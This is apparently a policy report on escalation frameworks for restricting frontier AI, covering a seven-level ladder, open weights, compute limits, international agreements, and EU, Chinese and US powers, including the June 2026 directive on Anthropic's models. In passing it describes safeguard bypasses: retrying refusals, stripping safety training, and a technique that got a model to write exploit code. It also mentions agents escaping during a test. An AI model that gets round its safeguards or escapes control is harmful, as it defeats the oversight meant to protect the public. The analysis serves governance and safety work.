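Mild measures work better when a regulator can also impose severe ones. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the bottom the regulator persuades and warns, further up it seeks civil and then criminal penalties, and at the top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves up when a company resists and back down when the company cooperates. It seldom reaches the top, but companies take its warnings seriously because it could. If the regulator could only close the company, managers could safely send a report late, knowing that officials wouldn't put thousands of people out of work over it.

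Frontier AI doesn't fit Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid perfectly. In the pyramid, the regulator responds mainly to how a company behaves, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule. In that case, starting with a warning would waste time, so the regulator must be able to go straight to the level that matches the danger.

### A ladder of seven levels

The ladder below is this report's own combination of measures that governments, companies and researchers have used or proposed. No government has adopted it. The starting times are rough estimates and apply only if everything in the last column already exists.

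| Level | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Time to start | Reversible? | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine reporting | Dangers that officials don't know about | Staff time; risk of leaks | Days | Yes | Definitions of what to report; a secure place to send it |
| 2. Extra testing and on-site evaluators | Capabilities and incidents that the developer missed or hid | Some delay; outsiders see company secrets | Days to weeks | Yes | Trained testers; agreed methods; a right of entry |
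| 3. Required safeguards | Misuse by ordinary users; theft of the weights | Engineering work; refusal of some legitimate requests | Days for filters, months for security | Mostly | A standard for "good enough"; people to attack the safeguards |
| 4. Access for vetted users only | Misuse by strangers | Lost sales; useful work that outsiders can't do | Days to weeks | Mostly | Identity checks; a list of who qualifies |
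| 5. Suspension of release | All outside misuse of the model | Lost revenue; disruption if people already use it | Hours | Easily before release, less so afterwards | Backup plans for critical users |
| 6. Halt to training and internal use | Loss of control, theft and runaway research inside the company | Idle staff and chips; a lost lead | Hours to stop, weeks to verify | The work can resume, but the lead may be gone | Inspectors; reliable logs; a definition of the work covered |
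| 7. Limits on computing power for all developers | Dangerous models from any developer, including unknown ones | Harmless research stops too | Months to years | In law, yes, but a burst of development may follow | A register of chips; monitored data centres; foreign cooperation |

Levels 1 and 2 are monitoring, and the others are restrictions. Which restrictions a government can legally impose depends on the country (see the next section).

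The levels run from least to most burdensome, but some of the more burdensome measures are quicker to carry out than milder ones. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, while security that would stop a well-resourced thief may take many months to build. If a regulator finds a dangerous model with weak safeguards, it may have to start at level 5 and move down to level 4 or 3 as the safeguards improve.

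Most plans fall short in the last column. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines what each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would need. Even level 1 takes work. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. The blueprint would also let companies black out parts of their public reports to protect trade secrets. Khan proposes that companies give the regulator a complete, confidential copy so that officials can check what the public version leaves out.

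At level 2, the blueprint requires a government evaluation before release. The evaluators can't block the release, and if they miss their deadline, the developer may go ahead. As Khan points out, the requirement is therefore only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. She suggests that the government could run the tests itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Building an industry of private assessors from nothing could take longer, and the assessors might be less independent.

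For level 4, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could use models made for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. An independent body would judge each model by its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and assign it to the strictest tier that any of these indicates. A moderately capable model that can acquire resources or start copies of itself would therefore face stricter rules than it would on its test scores alone.

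Vetting has weaknesses. An approved user can lend an account to someone else or have it stolen. Large organisations also find it easier to get approved than small ones, such as a hospital with one security specialist. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by deciding who qualifies before a crisis.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, levels 3 to 6 can no longer contain it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open Llama model for less than $200. The safeguards can be even easier to bypass. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese open models in 2026. One, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

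A regulator therefore has to decide whether to allow a developer to publish a model's weights before they are released, based on tests of the model with its refusals removed. The threshold for restricting publication should also be lower than the threshold for restricting access through the developer's own servers, because a mistake with a hosted model can be corrected. The regulator could allow hosted access with safeguards while the developer waits for permission to publish.

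Open models trail the best closed ones, which leaves some time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that the lag on its index of general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. For cyberattack capabilities, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag may be longer.

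If a regulator limits a new closed model to vetted security teams, those teams have, on these estimates, roughly four to seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with similar skills. If open developers face no restriction, keeping the closed model from the public much longer than that would achieve little. The lag could change, and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

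Restricting open models has drawbacks. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

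Both points can be true, and which matters more probably depends on the capability. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them, but hospitals can do much less with a model that helps design a virus. In 2024 a US government report, which Toh and Jain summarise, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act. The White House's new voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, even though a late decision does the most damage with these models.

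### A model used only inside its developer

Levels 4 and 5 do nothing about a model that a company uses only internally, although such a model can still escape, be stolen, or speed up research on its own successor. The trigger therefore needs to be an event earlier than a pre-release test, such as a set point in training or the first day that large numbers of employees use the model. Officials also have to know that the model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that developers report capabilities and incidents, and suggests staff interviews and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

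A halt to internal use is much harder to enforce than a suspension of release, because outsiders can see whether a public service is offline but not whether a research team is still using a model. To verify a halt, inspectors would need data centre records showing what the chips were running, and some assurance that nobody had edited those records.

According to Barnett, nobody can yet prove to outsiders that every copy of a deleted model is gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. After a serious trigger, the regulator would therefore have to keep watching the developer's computers long after the work had stopped.

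A complete halt would also stop the people trying to make the model safer. A regulator could let a small team keep testing and repairing it on isolated machines, unless the danger is that the model could escape from them.

### A model that hospitals and banks depend on

Suspension is cheapest before anyone uses a model. In the invented example from the section on capability evaluations, barring a release cost $20 billion in total and averted 90% of a possible $100 billion loss. That is better than doing nothing if the probability of the loss is above about 22%. If the model had already been in use for two years, and withdrawing it would cost $40 billion because hospitals and banks rely on it, the required probability would rise to about 44%, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

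Governments can act in advance to reduce the disruption that restricting an AI model would cause. European financial rules already require banks to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. A law could require hospitals and banks to keep a fallback for any critical task they give to an AI model, and to practise switching to it once a year. Developers could keep an older, less capable version ready as a fallback. Another company's model may not help, since a fair regulator would restrict every model of similar capability.

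The regulator could also withdraw a model in stages, first refusing new customers, then disabling the riskiest functions, and finally cutting off critical users, such as hospitals, after a notice period. This makes sense if the danger is misuse by strangers, because known hospitals can safely keep the model for longer. But if the danger is loss of control, a hospital network may be the worst place to leave it running.

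Open weights complicate this case too. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to fear that the supplier will withdraw it, but neither the supplier nor the government can switch off that copy if it proves dangerous.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrict

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to do so later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the creation of superintelligence, but the question also matters to people who think restrictions are unnecessary today.

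Barnett's argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running it may take only a few. It is therefore much easier for a government to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control one that already exists. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a more dangerous one. He lists 15 developments that would weaken governments' control and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

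| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less computing power; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Existing chips that officials can't find; new chips they can't track; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; a world with more rival powers |
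| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak deterrence |

Several of these problems make the others worse. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. As that requirement falls, smaller clusters of chips become dangerous, so officials have more places to monitor. If developers also learn to train one model across many small sites, each site may be under the legal limit while the whole project far exceeds it.

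The measures Barnett recommends now are fairly modest. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. He also wants them to keep advanced chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and fund research on monitoring.

The weakest part of the argument is its timing. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and treats this as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would have supported early action in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preparation. The measures might also spread out the supply chain he wants to keep concentrated, because buyers abroad could distrust chips that report their location and pay for rival factories. Even so, a register of large chip clusters is a small expense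 compared with losing the option of level 7, and governments would also need one to enforce several of the lower levels.

### Stopping large training runs

Level 7 depends on controlling chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues group the proposed methods by where they apply:

- **In the chip itself.** A chip might stop working unless the regulator renews its licence, or work at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody can combine thousands of them without permission.
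- **Along the supply chain.** A register would record each chip from the factory to the data centre, and sellers would have to check who their customers are.
- **In law.** Governments would limit production and exports, and license the largest users.

They argue that each group depends on the others. A register, for example, can show that a data centre holds 50,000 chips but can't stop it from using them. Some methods that change the chips aren't ready to use, and they wouldn't affect chips that companies have already bought.

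The proposed limits also vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify the amount of training to ban. The lowest limit is 10^24 operations and the highest is 10^27, a thousand times more. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. The lowest limit would forbid anyone to train GPT-4 again, and the highest would have allowed Grok 4.

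Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, which gives inspectors time to react. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 operations per second, so a cluster would need almost four months at full speed to reach his training limit of 10^27 operations. Miotti's speed limit is ten times lower, so the same training would take about three years.

### When one country restricts alone

A restriction in one country may move AI development elsewhere instead of stopping it. Researchers can take jobs abroad, investors can follow them, and foreign competitors can use the time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause in other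 countries, the gain might be a couple of years.

The objection applies mainly to levels 6 and 7. At levels 3 to 5, a government can apply the same rule to every hosted model sold in its market, including foreign ones, so a company can't avoid the restriction by moving abroad. Open weights are an exception because people can download them from anywhere. A six-month delay may also be enough to repair known software flaws, but it would be far too short to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is the purpose Scher and colleagues have in mind.

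### An agreement that states could verify

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

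Each country would verify the others' compliance in several steps:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections.
2. Inspectors watch the few factories that make advanced chips and record where new ones go.
3. Inspectors at the data centres check whether the chips are running old models or training new ones, and whether any permitted training uses only approved methods.
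4. Officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, because the agreement also bans research that would make AI more capable.

The research ban is the most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues say they aren't enthusiastic about it. A rough calculation shows why they included it. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks. After one year of progress at the fastest rate Barnett cites, they could do it in less than a month.

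This agreement would restrict development before any capability test had shown danger. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that stopping is much harder once the model exists. Violations would lead first to diplomacy and sanctions, then if necessary to action that disrupts the project. The restrictions could end after years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, but reaching that point might take decades. They concede that the plan would give up many benefits of AI as well as the American lead, and that it doesn't yet have political support. They therefore propose starting with transparency and small steps that build trust.

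Sceptics doubt that governments could verify such a deal. IAEA inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how many hidden chips would be enough for a dangerous model, and the number keeps falling. Governments would have to let rivals into military data centres or prove that those sites contain no AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Research is even harder to inspect, because a new training method can fit in a short file.

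Politics is another obstacle. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center says in the same article that formal talks with China on AI governance have almost no support among American policymakers.

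Supporters answer that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images and electricity records can also reveal a large data centre without anyone entering it. This argument is fairly convincing for today's frontier training, which needs huge buildings and a great deal of power. It is much weaker for small clusters and for research, where an agreement would depend on informants and intelligence agencies. A deal that covered only the largest data centres would be easier to verify but would become less useful each year as training methods improved.

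### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an alternative, mutual assured AI malfunction, that doesn't require rivals to sign anything. If one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, continue with cyberattacks on the data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. The paper also recommends that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

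Their plan is also an escalation ladder, but each state decides for itself when a rival has crossed the threshold. A false alarm could start a war, whereas at level 5 it would cost a company some revenue. Sabotage might also come too late, since destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The plan is most plausible for a project so large that rivals can see it months ahead, which is also the easiest case for inspectors. The two approaches can work together, as in Scher and colleagues' agreement, where the limit would at least make it clearer what counts as a violation.

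### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed on much less. In their first formal talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, the American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic concern and turned to US export controls. That November, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

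After President Xi's visit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents qualify, or what each side must share.

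The US-China alert channel was still unfinished in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on November 11 that the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

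Experts disagree about what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A cross-border break-in like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but also produce more messages about events that turn out to be harmless.

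The channel wouldn't restrict anyone, so it belongs at level 1 of the ladder and shares that level's prerequisites. According to Triolo, both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. The United States has no such federal rule yet. If an American model caused an incident in China, the US government might learn of it only if the developer chose to report it or the Chinese government got in touch.

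## Powers already in use in the EU, China and the United States

In June 2026 the United States took two frontier models offline without first publishing a threshold for doing so. The EU has published most of its steps in advance, but by early December it had only asked companies questions. China has a detailed emergency system, built mainly for disasters, accidents and epidemics, that it is now extending to AI.

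### From presumption to recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission several powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office could use them from August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

| Article | What allows the step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Training used more than 10^25 operations, or the Commission designates the model | The law treats the model as posing systemic risk, and its developer gets extra duties |
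| 90 | A panel of independent scientists suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or a model that belongs under Article 51 | The panel alerts the AI Office, which may use the powers below |
| 91 | The Commission wants to check compliance | It requests documents and other information by a deadline |
| 92 | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | It tests the model or appoints experts to do so, and can ask for access, including to source code |
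| 93 | The Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate" | It requests compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101 | A developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure | It fines the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The training threshold is the only number in the table that concerns the model itself. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that they will, and they can argue that their model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its test results or reach, for example if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. This partly makes up for the weakness of compute as an indicator.

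After that, officials decide whether a case moves forward. They can skip steps, for example by going straight from a panel alert to an evaluation. If the case began with a request for information, the AI Office can start its own evaluation once it judges the answers insufficient.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, this makes it easier to recall a model than to demand safeguards, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for safeguards. But the Act doesn't specify which test results or incidents would lead to a recall.

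The exit rule is also incomplete. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. But Article 93 sets no end date for a recall, and none of these articles sets a deadline for the Commission to move to the next step.

The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in turnover as much as €600 million. As a share of turnover, the EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times the largest single fine that California's SB 53 allows for the developers it covers.

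### Risk tiers and trigger points

The voluntary Code of Practice supplies some of the detail the Act leaves out. Developers who sign it define risk tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the developer's models have reached. Developers also describe the safeguards each tier requires, leave a safety margin, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

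The Code uses "trigger point" more narrowly than this report uses "trigger". In the Code, it means a moment between full assessments when the developer runs a lighter round of tests, for example because a set time has passed, training has used a certain amount of compute, or more users are about to get access. If the developer concludes a risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, hold the model back, or restrict or withdraw it.

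In effect, each company writes its own escalation framework and the AI Office checks it. The Code narrows the differences, because every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to set tiers for cyberattack in the EU even though its own policy has no such threshold. But two developers can still set their tiers at different levels. Meta refused to sign, and developers outside the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

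### What the Commission has done since August

Before its powers took effect, the Commission had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that both companies told the Commission about their summer break-ins before the public heard of them. The Commission also added 38 people to the AI Office.

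The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, dates them to Monday, August 24, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which was a Saturday. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

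On September 11 a reporter asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He didn't explain what would make a case extreme. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

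In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the AI Office had questioned. The office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On November 6 the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies file incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

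By November 24, OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered, and the Commission had imposed no penalty. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is expected to open a formal investigation in December or January.

More than four months after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the EU was still gathering information. This may have been reasonable, since the companies had halted some of the risky work themselves, and a regulator that demands changes before it understands the cause may demand the wrong ones. But neither the size of the incident nor the time that had passed obliged the Commission to do more.

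Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in a test when they escaped. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from development as well as from use. OpenAI probably has a weaker claim to the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected partners were already using, than for the unreleased model that ran beside it. If the exemption applies, the EU can keep a dangerous model out of its market but has little power over one that escapes before release, which was the danger in July.

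### China's emergency system

China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides government work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

The second phase is the most relevant to an escalation framework because it begins before any harm. When a natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency becomes more likely, the authorities issue a blue, yellow, orange or red warning. At blue or yellow, local governments activate their plans, gather information and keep the public informed. At orange or red, they also put rescue teams on standby, move people out of danger and close places at risk. Once an emergency has begun, they may restrict the use of equipment and premises, and stop business activities that could make the damage worse. That power probably covers data centres.

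China's national emergency plan of 2025 names AI among the risks officials have to prepare for. In the same year, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued non-binding guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services. They grade incidents as general, relatively major, major or particularly major, the same four levels that other parts of the emergency system use. A company that runs a chatbot can therefore fit an incident into procedures officials already know.

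Zhang and co-authors (2026) find that this system lacks thresholds for catastrophic risk. Severity levels work well for a data leak or a service that starts producing illegal content, because officials can grade the damage. They are much less useful for a model that could help someone make a virus but has not harmed anyone. The coloured warnings could in principle cover such a model, but officials would need to decide which test results justify a yellow warning and which a red one. The yellow and red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are an obvious starting point, though they remain voluntary.

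The Chinese government can still restrict AI services despite this gap. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But these rules deal mostly with content, personal data and training data. China could probably stop a release as quickly as the United States did in June, and developers there would have about as little published guidance on which dangerous capabilities would lead the government to do so.

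### The American order of June 2

In April Anthropic gave a small group of companies and security teams a preview of its Mythos model, under a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World reports that about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. The same skill would also help attackers, which led a US administration that disliked AI regulation to prepare for the most capable models.

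The White House order of June 2 gave agencies 60 days to build their classified cyber benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, and developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies. The order allows the government 30 days of early access, while an earlier plan reportedly allowed 90. Developers can help choose the trusted partners who get access after the government.

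This would have provided an indicator, a threshold and someone to apply it, but none of these was ready when Anthropic released its next models a week later.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer.

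On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that it was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether in London or in Anthropic's own San Francisco office.

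The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the letter didn't require it to cut off Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government has given few details of its reasons. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He wouldn't confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments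 review ordinary licence applications, so imposing the restriction took less interagency review than approving an exception to it would.

### Anthropic's objections

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said officials had described only one technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and had done so orally. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic objected that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

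Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit.

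If these tests are right, the order did very little for security, because foreigners could get the same help from a Chinese model. But the tests rest on the word of Anthropic, which chose the comparison and had a great deal of money at stake. The government may have worried more about what else the bypass could reach than about those particular flaws, since Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 without its safeguards "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). If outsiders could get past the safeguards in one place three days after the release, it was reasonable to ask whether they could do so elsewhere. Anthropic answers that thousands of hours of testing had found no method that worked broadly.

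### Is access to a model an export?

The department relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations allow the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Both provisions are a poor fit. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown grants that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

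The more basic difficulty is whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and the advice is still on its website. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests some legislators think the current law doesn't cover it.

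The government's best reply is probably that users can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument. The regulations let foreigners in the United States receive software in compiled form, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

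Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether the directive was legal. A later administration could then use the same letter with that question unresolved.

### How the restriction ended

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Tech Policy Press). The partners were American companies and agencies, including some that run critical infrastructure. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, although that model had the stronger safeguards.

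The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the president's order had disclaimed any preclearance requirement four weeks earlier.

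Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did say this about the old safeguards, their finding is hard to reconcile with the order.

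Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, computing power for government tests, and help with a common industry standard. It presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work. Officials may have made some of them a condition of lifting the controls, but a future developer in the same position can't tell which.

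The company also began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two. A regulator could use such a scale as an indicator, imposing a restriction for high scores and a repair deadline for moderate ones. The regulator would need its own staff to do the scoring.

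### The order against the five parts of a framework

| Part | Settled before June 12 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A classified cyber benchmark, ordered but not yet built | Officials acted on a report of a bypass |
| Trigger | None | Officials judged the risk to be too high |
| Response level | Export licences, which the government had never been known to require for a particular frontier model | A ban on foreign users, which became a shutdown for everyone |
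| Decision-maker | Commerce for export letters; the NSA director for classifying models | The commerce secretary signed, without an interagency review |
| Exit rule | None | A partial exemption after 14 days and full lifting after 18 |

Only the decision-maker was close to settled in advance, and even there two officials had a claim to the role. The rest was improvised. The response level worked least well, because nobody seems to have checked whether Anthropic could tell foreigners from Americans. The restriction was meant to keep the tool from Chinese spies, but it also took it away from American hospitals and banks that might have used it to repair their systems.

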